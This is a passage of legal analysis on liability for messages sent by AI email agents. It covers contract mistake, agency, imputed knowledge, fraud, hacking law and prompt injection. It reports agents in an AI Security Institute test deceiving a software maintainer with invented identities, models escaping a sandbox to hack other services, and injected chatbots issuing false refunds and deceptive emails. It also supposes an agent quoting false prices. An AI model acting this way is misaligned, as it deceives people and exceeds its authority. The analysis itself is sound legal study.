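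More than 15,000 people have joined the case's collective claim of age discrimination. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to end that claim and to refuse the wider class actions. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features, and argues that because recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, the court could judge agency only job by job. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

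If courts extended this reasoning to customer emails, a vendor that ran a firm's inbox could be the firm's legal agent. That would address a weakness in the agency view, which leaves the recipient with nobody else to sue if the firm successfully denies the AI agent's authority. The vendor might be liable, as a human agent would be, for claiming authority it lacked. The boiler manufacturer could then sue the vendor, which might be able to pay, for its loss on the £60,000 order.

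It would be a considerable extension, though, because *Mobley* depends on discrimination statutes that mention agents, and the court has not considered who is bound by a promise. The argument would also depend on what the vendor did, since a vendor that manages a firm's customer service day to day looks much more like an agent than one that sells software the firm sets up itself.

### The AI Security Institute's test

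In July 2026, AI agents sent unauthorized messages during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. The *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Almost all of this action involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the rest involved an OpenAI model. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

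Anthropic had developed the model, but AISI was testing and operating it. AISI gave the agents internet access and turned off filters that normally block dangerous behavior. It acknowledged that these choices partly enabled what happened, and that its monitoring was not designed to catch such behavior in real time. But AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate such agents safely.

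If the maintainer had lost money, he or she would have had arguments against both AISI, which could have restricted the agent's internet access, and Anthropic, which had trained the model. AISI had not specifically told the agent to avoid manipulating people. According to its report, it had not previously been clear that a model trained to behave well needed such an instruction. An operator that relies on that training has a reason to ask the developer to share the loss, though AISI had also switched off some of Anthropic's filters.

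The test involved unusual settings and a difficult hacking task, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary email agent will deceive a customer. In business, the roles can be even more divided than they were in the test. One company may train the model, a public body may test it, a vendor may build it into an email agent, and a heating firm may run the agent with settings that nobody tested.

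### Whether developers can police every use

Critics of shared responsibility argue that a developer cannot police what every customer does with its model. "You can have 40% off" is a serious mistake if the heating firm's agent sends it but correct for a shop that is holding a sale, and the developer does not know which promotions are genuine. To find out, it would have to read businesses' correspondence and learn their pricing, which many of them would not want. A developer that lets people download its model may be unable to see how they use it at all. If developers had to pay for every bad message, they might raise their prices or refuse to serve small businesses.

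Most of this objection is right, but it applies only to making developers responsible for every message. They could instead be responsible for failures they can prevent without watching each customer. A developer can measure how often its model disobeys clear instructions about prices, and warn customers about the result, without knowing the firm's prices. A vendor can set a low sending limit by default, require approval for attachments, and tell customers before it changes the model. Developers and vendors are also best able to build the engineering controls that Desai and Riedl prefer, which is another reason for them to share responsibility.

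The cause of the failure would then determine how to divide the loss. If the heating firm left last year's promotion in a folder labeled "current offers", the firm should bear most of the loss. If the agent ignored a clear ban on refunds, the vendor and developer are more responsible. If the vendor supplied an agent to answer delivery questions but let it email the whole customer list by default, the vendor looks careless even if the model worked as well as any other.

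Dividing the loss this way requires evidence of what caused it, which may be spread among three companies. The firm has the instructions, the vendor has the logs, and the developer has the test results. A customer with a £200 claim should not have to work out which company caused her loss, which is a good reason to let her claim from the firm first and leave the companies to divide the cost.

### The heating firm's claim against its vendor

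If the heating firm pays its vendor £250 a month under a contract with terms like Anthropic's, the cap would be £3,000. If 30 customers accepted the offer before the firm withdrew it, the firm would owe them £10,800 and have to bear at least £7,800 of that itself. If all 400 accepted before the firm could act, it would owe £144,000 and bear at least £141,000.

The firm could easily recover less than £3,000. It must first show that the vendor broke the contract, which is difficult if the vendor supplied the agent "as is". The vendor might also argue that the £360 discounts are lost revenue, which the contract excludes completely. The firm could answer that it is paying money out to customers because the agent failed, not missing out on sales. But it would have to deduct what it gained from any customer who renewed only because of the offer.

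English law may give the firm a way around the cap. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that uses its own standard terms can generally rely on such a limit only if it is reasonable. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), faulty software overstated a council's population, so the council set its local tax too low. The council lost about £1.3 million, but the contract capped the supplier's liability at £100,000. The courts held the cap unreasonable, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance. A small heating firm that could not negotiate its terms might make a similar argument. A vendor that charges £250 a month could reply that it cannot insure every customer's business at that price. The Act may not apply if foreign law governs the contract.

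Without the cap, the firm could claim the full £10,800, but a court might reduce that because the firm was careless in letting the agent email so many people. A reduction of one third would leave it with £7,200. If the firm had accepted the other 370 renewals after discovering the mistake, it would have lost another £133,200, and the vendor could fairly argue that this part of the loss came from the firm's own decision.

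## Whose knowledge and intention count when no person wrote the message

Many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or meant. A customer cannot enforce an offer if she knew it was a mistake, and a false statement is fraud only if somebody was dishonest about it. A court can ask an employee who wrote an email what he or she was thinking, but when an AI agent writes it, no person chose the words, and perhaps nobody at the business read them before the recipient did.

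On the tool view, only the business's own staff have a state of mind, so a court would look at what the people who set up or ran the agent knew and intended. On the agency view, the court could treat information the agent held as the business's knowledge, as it would with information held by a clerk. Supporters of the care view would mostly avoid the problem by using objective standards. If developers share responsibility, what their staff knew about the model also matters.

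### Quoine v. B2C2

The leading judgment on this problem is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software that placed orders without human involvement.

On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing new orders, and over the next six days the exchange began to run out of them. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers trading with borrowed money might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought the cryptocurrency Ether for them at the best price available. Soon the best price available was B2C2's. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had given its software a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for one Ether, to use when it had too little market data. The going rate was about 0.04 Bitcoin. In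 13 trades at roughly 250 times that rate, B2C2 received about 3,092 Bitcoin for Ether worth about 12.

Quoine canceled the trades the next day, although its terms made completed orders "irreversible". B2C2 sued. Quoine's main defense was unilateral mistake, which prevents a party from enforcing a contract if it knew the other party was mistaken about a fundamental term. But nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades until they were over.

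Four of the five judges found Quoine in breach of contract. They described B2C2's software as deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, and held that the relevant state of mind for such software is the programmer's. Quoine had to show that Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would accept the fallback price, and that he set it to take advantage of such mistakes. The court would also consider anything he learned between setting the price and the making of the contract, so that nobody could discover an error and profit by leaving the software running. Boonen had set the price mainly to keep his software working and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. The majority also thought the two customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract.

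Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He wrote, "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what the computers had done. That was easy to answer because B2C2 had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". He would have let Quoine reverse the trades, since B2C2 would lose only a windfall and nobody had suggested that a reversal would harm anyone else.

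The majority considered this approach artificial, because both sides had chosen to trade through software without a chance to review each deal. That reasoning is persuasive for professional traders on an exchange with written rules, but less so for a heating firm and its customers, who never agreed to treat the software's decisions as final.

### Applying the rule to language models

The majority's rule works because Boonen had typed the number 10 into his program, and a court could ask him why. Nobody typed 40% into the heating firm's agent, so a court could not ask anyone why they chose that figure. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for an artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

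Whether software is deterministic may be the wrong test. With many language models, a business can make the reply to a given message nearly the same every time, but the model's builders still could not predict that reply. Boonen's state of mind was useful because he had chosen the price himself.

A court that applied the rule to a language model would have to decide whose state of mind to examine. The developer's engineers trained the model but had never heard of the heating firm. The vendor's staff wrote general instructions for email agents. The firm's office manager added the ban on refunds and left the agent running. The manager seems the best choice because only she had any intention about the firm's prices, and the majority's rule already covers "the person running the algorithm". For its Model Law, UNCITRAL considered a similar rule that would have had courts infer a user's state of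 mind from how the system was designed and put into operation, but it decided to leave the matter to judges.

The manager's intention shows that the 40% offer was a mistake, but the firm must also show what the customer knew. If she read the email herself, this is an ordinary question about a person's knowledge. The difficulty in *Quoine*, deciding whose knowledge counts when software acts for a party, arises only if she was using software too.

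Suppose the agent offers 99% off instead, and a customer's AI assistant accepts at 3 a.m. because she told it to take any good renewal offer. Under the majority's rule, she could probably keep the discount because she did not set up the assistant to exploit errors. She would lose if she had told it to look for pricing mistakes and accept them before the seller noticed. Under Mance's approach, she would lose in both cases, since any reasonable customer who saw the offer would realize something had gone wrong. His result seems better, because otherwise customers could gain a legal advantage by not reading their email. But he relied on equity, a more flexible branch of judge-made law, and the majority noted that English cases lean against using equity to undo a contract for one side's mistake.

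### When a recipient cannot rely on an error

The rule on unilateral mistake is much older than software. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, an English case from 1939, the sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant per piece. There were about three skins to a pound, so the buyer would have paid roughly a third of the intended price. The earlier negotiations had used prices per piece, as was the custom of the trade, and the judge held that the buyer "could not reasonably have supposed" that the offer was what the sellers intended.

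The mistake must be about the terms of the contract, not just the reasons for making it. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), a company settled a claim over a delayed ship too cheaply because an employee had used the wrong date for the end of unloading. The other side noticed and kept quiet, but the settlement was still binding because the date was not one of its terms. Likewise, if the heating firm's manager had approved a 40% discount because she wrongly believed a competitor was offering one, the firm would have to honor it even for a customer who knew she was wrong.

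The agent's offer is different because nobody at the firm wanted to charge £540 for the plan. On the agency view, a customer could reply that a clerk who trusted an out-of-date leaflet would have meant the price he quoted. But if she knew the leaflet was out of date, she would struggle to show that she believed the clerk had authority to offer that price. The firm would probably win against her on either argument.

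American law is somewhat more generous to the party that made the mistake. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a party that did not bear the risk of its mistake can avoid the contract if the other party had reason to know of the mistake or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A court might well decide that a business bears the risk of its own AI agent's errors, at least when the customer had no reason to suspect an error.

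Section 10 of UETA adds two rules for changes and errors in electronic messages. One applies when the parties have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors. Suppose the heating firm and a boiler manufacturer agree to check every order with a confirmation code, and the firm's software turns an order for 10 boilers into one for 100. If the firm followed the procedure and the manufacturer skipped a check that would have revealed the error, the firm can avoid the effect of the erroneous order.

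UETA's other rule protects individuals who make an error while dealing with an electronic agent. A customer who types "11 plans" instead of "1 plan" can avoid being bound by the order if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must report the error promptly, return or destroy what she received as instructed, and not have benefited from it. The drafters suggested that businesses add a confirmation screen. An AI agent could easily do the same thing by repeating the order and asking the customer to confirm it.

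Neither rule would help an American business whose agent invents a discount, unless a security procedure would have caught it. The drafters called an electronic agent's own error a "system error" and left it to the ordinary law of mistake. UETA therefore gives a customer who mistypes an order more protection than a business whose software misstates a price. That is reasonable, since the business chose the software and can add safeguards.

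The optional article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law deals with unexpected actions by an automated system, whether they result from programming errors, interference by outsiders or the system working as designed. A business normally bears the risk of what its system does. Under article 8, however, the other party cannot rely on an action if the business could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the business did not expect it. The parties can agree on a different rule.

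The first condition could be hard for businesses that use AI agents to meet. Language models are known to invent things sometimes, so a customer could argue that any business should expect an unauthorized discount sooner or later. The business would answer that it could not have expected this particular offer. UNCITRAL's guide mentions the type of transaction and usual trade practices as relevant, which supports the business when the offer is extreme. Even if the business does not meet the condition, article 8 leaves the ordinary law of mistake in place, so a customer who knew about the error should still lose.

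### A 40% offer and a 99% offer

At 40% off, the heating firm's plan costs £540. That is a believable price, so the discount alone does not show that anyone knew it was a mistake.

A few of the 400 customers may have realized that the discount was a mistake. One might have phoned the day before and been told there were no discounts this year. Another might have forwarded the email to a friend, saying "they've messed up, renew before they notice". The firm could refuse to honor these customers' discounts, but it would need evidence of what each one knew, and looking for it would often cost more than the £360 at stake.

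At 99% off, a year of boiler cover would cost £9. If all 400 customers accepted, the firm would lose £356,400, but it should not have to bear that loss. Each customer has probably paid around £900 before, and a single engineer's visit would cost far more than £9, so they would likely know the price was a mistake. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), an online shop in Singapore listed laser printers for S$66 instead of S$3,854, a discount of about 98%. Six buyers ordered more than 1,600 of them, and the Court of Appeal held that they knew the price was a mistake.

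The firm would not need an admission to prove what a person knew. The Singapore Court of Appeal explained in *Quoine* that a judge can infer a person's actual knowledge partly from what a reasonable person would have known, and that someone who deliberately ignores the obvious counts as knowing it. English judges are likely to reason similarly.

The wording can matter as much as the figure, since £9 is an ordinary promotional price for "your first month" but not for "your whole year". A discount of two thirds, about the size of the error in *Hartog*, would be harder to judge because householders know less about service plan prices than dealers know about hare skin prices. The customer's behavior also matters, as it did in the dispute over the chatbot's 80% discount code.

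### Imputed knowledge

The law generally treats a principal as knowing what its legal agent knows, if the information is material to the agent's work. Lawyers call this imputed knowledge. If a customer tells the heating firm's showroom clerk that her new boiler smells of gas, the firm cannot defend itself by saying that the clerk forgot to tell anyone. Without this rule, a business could protect itself by making sure that bad news never reached its managers.

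Suppose the customer emails the firm's AI agent instead, and it replies with a delivery date for her spare parts. No employee reads the exchange. According to Mik, DeMott thinks imputing an AI agent's knowledge to the business could "simplify litigation", because outsiders usually struggle to prove what a company knew. It could also reduce the advantage a business gets from using software that is hard to inspect. But DeMott opposes treating AI agents as legal agents, and presents this as one consequence of doing so.

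Mik is more cautious and warns that a business could be taken to know everything its agent had access to, processed or inferred, and perhaps even what the agent could reasonably have inferred. Mik also doubts that the rule makes sense for information in a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine the model's output. The rule developed for knowledge in human brains, and extracting a particular fact from the weights is technically difficult.

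This objection is convincing for facts that a model picked up in training. If its training data included a news report about a dangerous valve, it would be unfair to treat every heating firm that uses the model as having read the report. The customer's email about the smell of gas is different because it is in the firm's own inbox, where the firm can find it and has good reason to look. A court would not need to decide whether software can know anything, because a business that invites customers to write to an address can fairly bear the consequences of not reading what they send.

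Imputed knowledge would also produce strange results in ratification, which requires the principal to know what happened. If the agent's record of its own emails counted as the firm's knowledge, the firm would know about the 40% offer as soon as the agent sent it. An automatic payment system that accepted renewals could then ratify the offer before anyone at the firm had learned of it. Courts would do better to require that a person had learned of the emails, or had good reason to investigate and chose not to.

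### Fraud and defamation

Under the English rule from *Derry v Peek* (1889), a false statement is fraudulent if the person making it knows it is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true. The heating firm's manager did not know about the 40% offer, so the firm did not commit fraud. The firm would commit fraud if she found the emails at 9 a.m. and let the agent send more, planning to collect the renewals and refuse the discount later. The distinction matters because an English business cannot use a contract to exclude liability for its own fraud.

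The question is harder when the relevant knowledge is split across the business. Suppose an engineer knows that a boiler is unreliable, but the firm's AI agent, which has no access to the engineer's reports, tells a customer that it is very dependable. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an owner knew that his bungalow had serious defects, and his agent innocently gave a buyer a good report of it. The English Court of Appeal refused to combine the owner's knowledge with the agent's statement to establish fraud. A court would probably decide differently if the firm had kept the engineer's reports from the AI agent so that it would keep praising the boiler.

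A court applying an objective standard of honesty must still consider a person's state of mind. As Mance explained in his dissent, English judges first establish what a defendant actually knew, and only then decide whether the conduct was dishonest by ordinary standards. They therefore have no conduct to judge if nobody knew anything.

Defamation depends much less on intention in England. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper invented a disreputable churchwarden called Artemus Jones, and a real barrister of that name sued and won, although the writer and editor said they had never heard of him. So the local plumber whom the heating firm's agent falsely described as unlicensed would not have to prove that anyone meant to harm him. But state of mind can matter to some defenses. A business that relies on the public interest defense must show that it reasonably believed publication was in the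 public interest, which is difficult if nobody there knew about the message.

In the United States, the plumber would generally have to prove at least negligence, while a politician would have to prove knowledge or recklessness. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the newspaper had published an advertisement that contradicted articles in its own files. The Supreme Court held that the files did not prove knowledge, because the relevant state of mind was that of the people responsible for publishing the advertisement. By the same reasoning, a politician could not prove that a business knew a message was false just by showing that its AI agent had access to the correct information.

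### Hacking laws

An AI agent may break into a computer system to send a message or find the addresses it needs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a controlled environment and hacked another company "without human direction", according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. The target was Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reports that the models used exposed logins to enter at least four other services and argues that a human who did the same would have committed a felony.

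Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing in late September 2026 that both civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly suited to holding anyone liable for what autonomous agents do. He does not regard the agents' actions as independent of their creators, Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC*. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires that a person "intentionally access" a computer. If nobody told the software to break in, prosecutors may be unable to find a person with that intention. The same wording applies when victims sue for damages under the Act.

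Similarly, the basic offense in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that a person intends to gain access to a program or data and knows that the access is unauthorized. Suppose the heating firm's manager tells the agent to find more customers in Leeds, and it uses a leaked password to copy a competitor's mailing list. The manager has probably not committed the offense. She probably does commit it if she then reads the agent's log, sees where the addresses came from and tells it to go back for more.

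The gap is therefore widest for businesses that give broad instructions and do not check how the agent carries them out. One response is to put duties directly on developers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill the Washington Examiner describes, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow dangerous models and report incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation. A court would still have to decide whether the heating firm had hacked its competitor.

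### Treating software as if it had intentions

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that the problem is smaller than it looks, because legal intent has always been more than a report of what was in someone's mind. Courts use intent to decide which acts have legal effect, who deserves blame and who should bear a risk, and they often infer it from conduct or attribute one person's intent to another. On this view, a court could treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and attribute that conduct to a person or company, without deciding whether software has a mind. Gervais and Nay propose a list of factors for deciding when to do this, and they point to experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed strategies of their own.

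This approach could close a gap in fraud law. Suppose an agent's log shows that it looked up the correct price, quoted a lower one to 50 customers because that produced more sales, and then billed them all at the higher price. If a salesperson had done this, the employer would usually be liable for the fraud. There seems to be little reason to treat a business more favorably because it used software, particularly when it keeps the money.

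The approach is less convincing for crimes that carry a prison sentence. A conviction expresses blame, and a manager who neither knew about nor suspected the false prices does not deserve it, however purposeful the software's behavior looks. Gervais and Nay's method allows for this, since they would decide the question separately for each legal rule. But a business then could not be sure in advance when a court would treat its agent's conduct as intentional.

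Consumer law mostly avoids these difficulties. In the United States, the FTC can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, without proving that anyone meant to deceive. The test in UK law is likewise the effect on the average consumer. Zweifel-Keegan contrasts this with hacking law, and expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorized a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Such logs might persuade a regulator to be lenient, but would not make the statement true. If the heating firm refuses to honor the 40% discount, it will have advertised a price it would not accept, and a regulator could act even though nobody at the firm knew about the emails until morning.

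## Whether it matters that an outsider steered the agent

An AI agent that answers a business's email has to read messages from strangers. Prompt injection means putting instructions into text that an AI agent will read, so that the agent acts on them as if they came from the business. If it works, the stranger can make the agent send a message of the stranger's choosing from the business's real address.

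Inti De Ceukelaire, a security researcher, tested customer-service chatbots over a few weekends in 2026 and earned more than $50,000 in rewards for reporting their flaws. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes how one company's chatbot sent a third party a deceptive email from the company's own support address. It also describes an agent that issued a $4,200 refund after mistaking a forged approval for a real one, and another that quoted a promotional code that did not exist.

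Criminals may do the same on a larger scale. Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* (2026) quotes a security executive who predicts, "You're going to start to see agents getting hacked, not people." It adds that in many recent incidents, agents acted in unintended ways without being hacked.

An outsider who steers an agent into deceiving customers is liable to them for fraud, but is usually hard to find and may have no money. In practice, the loss therefore has to fall on the business or the customer, although the outsider has wronged both.

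### Forged letters and deceived employees

If a stranger copies the heating firm's letterhead, forges the manager's signature and posts customers an offer of 40% off, the offer does not bind the firm, because the firm did nothing to make customers believe it was genuine. Clayton Utz's *The legal ramifications of a falsely applied electronic signature* describes the same default rule for electronic documents in Australia, under which a document signed without the named person's authority is void unless apparent authority, estoppel or ratification applies.

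Suppose the stranger phones the firm's sales clerk, pretends to be the owner, and tells the clerk to email the offer to every customer. The customers receive it from an employee whose job includes sending such emails. Apparent authority protects them because it does not depend on why the clerk went beyond the firm's real instructions.

The firm cannot easily get out of the contract by proving the fraud, either. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a party deceived by an outsider can generally avoid the contract unless the other side acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the deception, and has given value or materially relied on the deal. A customer who has paid £540 for her renewal has given value. English law also tends to treat a deceived person's decision as a real one. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), fraudsters tricked a customer into telling her bank to send £700,000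 abroad, and the UK Supreme Court considered the instruction valid because she had given it herself.

In most cases, a steered AI agent is closer to the deceived clerk than to the forged letter. As with a forgery, a stranger chose the message and nobody at the firm wanted to send it. But the stranger needed an agent that the firm had connected to its inbox, customer list and mail account, whereas a forger needs nothing from the firm.

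The firm's best answer is that a deceived clerk could have noticed the fraud and chose to send the email, whereas a stranger who steers an AI agent is operating the firm's equipment almost directly. If a burglar broke into the office and sent the offer from the manager's computer, the firm could fairly call it a forgery. This answer is more convincing if the stranger had to defeat serious protections than if an ordinary-looking email was enough to steer the agent.

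### Attribution rules for electronic messages

Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". The Massachusetts Legislature's *Attribution of electronic signature; effect* uses the same words. Anyone relying on the record can prove that it was the person's act in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure was effective. Under the drafters' comments, an electronic agent's actions count as the acts of the person using it, but that person can present evidence of forgery.

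The drafters thought proof of a security procedure might be needed to answer a claim that a hacker had intervened. Such proof is useful if the firm denies that its systems sent an email, but much less useful if an outsider steered the agent, because the firm will then admit that its systems sent it. A technical check can confirm the sending address without showing whose instructions the agent followed. Section 9 leaves that problem to other law.

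Article 13 of UNCITRAL's Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a 1996 template for national laws, has a more detailed rule. A message counts as the sender's if it came from "an information system programmed by, or on behalf of, the originator to operate automatically". The heating firm's agent fits this description even when a stranger has steered it, though the rule was probably not written for software that takes instructions from its incoming mail.

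Article 13 also lets a recipient rely on some messages that the sender never authorized. The recipient may do so if it properly applied a checking procedure to which the sender had agreed, or if the message resulted from the actions of someone whose relationship with the sender gave them access to its method of identifying its messages, such as a dishonest bookkeeper who knows the password. A stranger has no such relationship, so the second rule does not easily cover an agent steered by an outsider. But the official guide, UNCITRAL (1999), describes the rule's effect more broadly: the side whose negligence led to an unauthorized message is responsible for it. On that reading, the firm would bear the loss if it had carelessly exposed its agent to strangers.

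The sender can stop further reliance by giving recipients notice and a reasonable time to react, but the notice is not retroactive. If the heating firm disowned the offer at 9 a.m., a customer who was entitled to rely on it at 7 a.m. would keep her discount.

According to a note by the commission's secretariat, UNCITRAL (2026), countries have not widely enacted the paragraphs on reliance, perhaps because those paragraphs allocate risk as well as identify the sender. The secretariat is considering whether a planned consolidated text should keep them. It also suggests replacing the provision on automatic systems with the 2024 Model Law's rule, which attributes a system's actions to its user.

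The 2024 text's article on unexpected actions applies only to actions already attributed to a party, and UNCITRAL intended it to cover interference by outsiders. UNCITRAL must therefore have expected at least some messages to be attributed to the business even after an outsider had interfered with them. This counts against the heating firm if it argues that the stranger was the user.

### Carelessness with seals, passwords and email accounts

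A recipient might argue that the firm's carelessness prevents it from disowning the message, which is a form of estoppel. Judges have been reluctant to accept this argument when the firm was only ordinarily careless with something valuable. In *Bank of Ireland v Evans' Trustees* (1855), a charity's trustees left their official seal with their secretary, who used it to forge documents and dispose of the charity's stock. The House of Lords allowed the trustees to disown the documents because their carelessness was too remote from the forged transactions.

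Carelessness in the transaction itself can lead to a different result. In *London Joint Stock Bank v Macmillan* (1918), a partner in a business signed a check for £2 with enough blank space for a clerk to turn it into £120, and the business bore the loss. But the business owed its bank a special duty to write checks carefully, and a business does not owe that duty to everyone it emails.

The modern cases involve passwords. In *Williams Group v Crocker* (2016), somebody used an electronic signature system to put the signature of Crocker, a company director, on a personal guarantee to a supplier without his knowledge. Crocker had never changed the password he was given. The New South Wales Court of Appeal held that the guarantee did not bind him. As Allens' *E-signature a case study but not a test case* (2016) explains, failing to change a password did not amount to telling the supplier that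 somebody else could sign for him. HopgoodGanim's *The risks of accepting electronic signatures* adds that Crocker had not set up the system himself and the supplier did not know he used it.

The heating firm is in a weaker position than Crocker because it set up the agent and gave it the job of writing to customers, who saw the firm's address on every email. Allens also notes that a company can represent, through the way it organizes itself, that its staff have authority, which could not apply to Crocker as an individual. In *Pacific Carriers v BNP Paribas* (2004), Australia's highest court held a bank bound by documents that a manager had signed and stamped without authority, because the bank had given her the position and the stamp. Assigning the customer inbox to an AI agent seems closer to what the bank did than to neglecting a password.

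An American court has considered dividing the loss. In *Beau Townsend Ford v Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker got into a car dealer's email account and told another dealer, which was buying 20 vehicles, where to send payment. The buyer sent the hacker more than $700,000. A federal appeals court sent the case back for a trial on whether each dealer had taken ordinary care, so that the loss could be divided according to fault. On that approach, a manufacturer that ships £60,000 worth of boilers to an unfamiliar address without phoning to check might bear much of its own loss, while a householder who accepts a plausible renewal offer might bear less because they have done little wrong.

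### The rule for payment orders

Banks have long had a similar problem, because a bank that receives an electronic order to pay $80,000 from a company's account cannot see who typed it. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a template for state commercial law in the United States, sets out who bears the loss if the order was unauthorized. It mainly covers business payments, since a separate federal law covers most consumers' electronic transfers.

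The New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025) contains the main rule. A payment order binds the customer if the customer authorized it or if agency law makes it binding. If neither is true, the bank can still hold the customer to the order when three conditions are met:

- The bank and the customer had agreed on a security procedure for checking orders.
- The procedure was a commercially reasonable way to prevent unauthorized orders.
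- The bank proves that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any restrictions the customer had set.

The order is then effective "whether or not authorized". A judge decides whether the procedure was commercially reasonable by considering the customer's wishes, the usual size and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures that similar banks and customers use.

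Two cases show how a bank's security procedure can affect who bears the loss. Thieves took about $589,000 from Patco, a construction company in Maine, over several days in 2009. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the bank's procedure was not commercially reasonable, partly because its system had flagged the payments as risky and nobody had acted. Choice Escrow, a Missouri company, lost $440,000 in a similar theft. It had turned down an option that required two employees to approve each transfer, and in 2014 another appeals court ruled that it had to bear the loss.

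Even when the bank meets all the conditions, the customer has one more defense. Under the section reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203*, the bank bears the loss if the customer proves that the thief was not someone the customer had trusted with payments, had not entered through the customer's systems, and had not obtained the security information from a source the customer controlled. A company that can trace the leak to the bank therefore does not pay. The customer's fault is irrelevant, so a company whose laptop was hacked pays even if it was careful.

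Baird Holm's *Bank Frauds and Fallout* also applies Article 4A to cases where fraudsters trick people into making payments. It notes that banks cannot manually review every transaction without drastically slowing commerce. If the deceived employee had authority to make the payment, the bank may not need to rely on the security procedure, because the order was authorized in the ordinary way. If an outsider steered a company's AI agent into making the payment, the company would probably bear the loss too, since the outsider got in through its systems.

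### Using the same rule for messages

Suppose the heating firm and its boiler manufacturer agree that any order above £5,000 needs a one-time code from the manager's phone. A stranger then steers the firm's email agent into ordering £60,000 of boilers.

If the manufacturer ships the boilers without asking for the code, it should bear the loss. The manufacturer could hardly argue that the agent appeared to have authority when the manufacturer had agreed not to rely on an email alone. If the firm had let the agent read the codes and the order arrived with a correct one, the firm should pay, even though a stranger caused the order. If the firm could prove that the stranger had stolen the code from the manufacturer's computers, the manufacturer would bear the loss. Each company would answer for the systems it controls, and a court would not have to decide whether the agent was more like a tool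 used by a forger or an employee who had been deceived.

This would work well between companies that trade regularly, but most people who receive a business's emails have never agreed on a procedure with it. They look at the sender's address, which is no longer enough under Article 4A. The New York State Senate's *Security Procedure* and the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Sec. 336.4A-201* (2025) both contain the current definition, under which requiring an order to come from a known email address "is not by itself a security procedure".

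Without an agreed procedure, a bank that acts on an unauthorized order bears the loss unless agency law makes the order binding. That is fair to banks, which can insist on a procedure before they accept orders. Applying the same rule to the heating firm's 400 customers would be unfair, because only the firm could have set up a procedure.

The firm could set up a procedure for verifying its messages at little expense. According to the guide to Article 13, a sender can choose a procedure by itself and agree to honor messages that pass it, although the rule does not cover open communication without any prior agreement. The firm might tell customers at sign-up that an offer is valid only if it also appears on their account page. A customer could check this in a minute, and a stranger who had steered only the email agent could not change the page. Signed credentials might eventually make such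 checks automatic. Until then, the procedure depends heavily on customers remembering the notice, and few would remember one from the small print of a contract they signed three years earlier.

### The heating firm's offer, with a stranger behind it

Suppose a stranger's email caused the heating firm's agent to send the 40% offer. If the stranger is one of the 400 customers, he cannot claim the discount, because he knows the firm did not mean to offer it. The other 399 know nothing about him, and their discounts would cost the firm £143,640.

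The tool view is least certain when an outsider steered the agent. Its supporters could call the emails the firm's own, since the firm deployed the agent, chose its settings and left it open to outside instructions. They could also treat the agent as the outsider's tool while he was steering it. The first answer seems better when the agent was doing its normal job of reading mail, because the firm never lost control of its systems and the outsider only took advantage of how the firm had set them up.

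On the agency view, the stranger makes almost no difference, because the customers saw the same believable offer either way. The firm would have a defense if the email itself looked suspicious, for example because it asked customers to pay into an unfamiliar bank account.

The stranger's role matters most under the care view, because English negligence law does not usually hold people liable for a third party's deliberate wrongdoing. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), the owner of an empty cinema was not liable when vandals started a fire there that damaged neighboring buildings. But a defendant that creates a danger for others to exploit can be liable, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce would make an exception for misuse that a company could and should have prevented. After public demonstrations such as De Ceukelaire's, a business can hardly call this kind of misuse unforeseeable.

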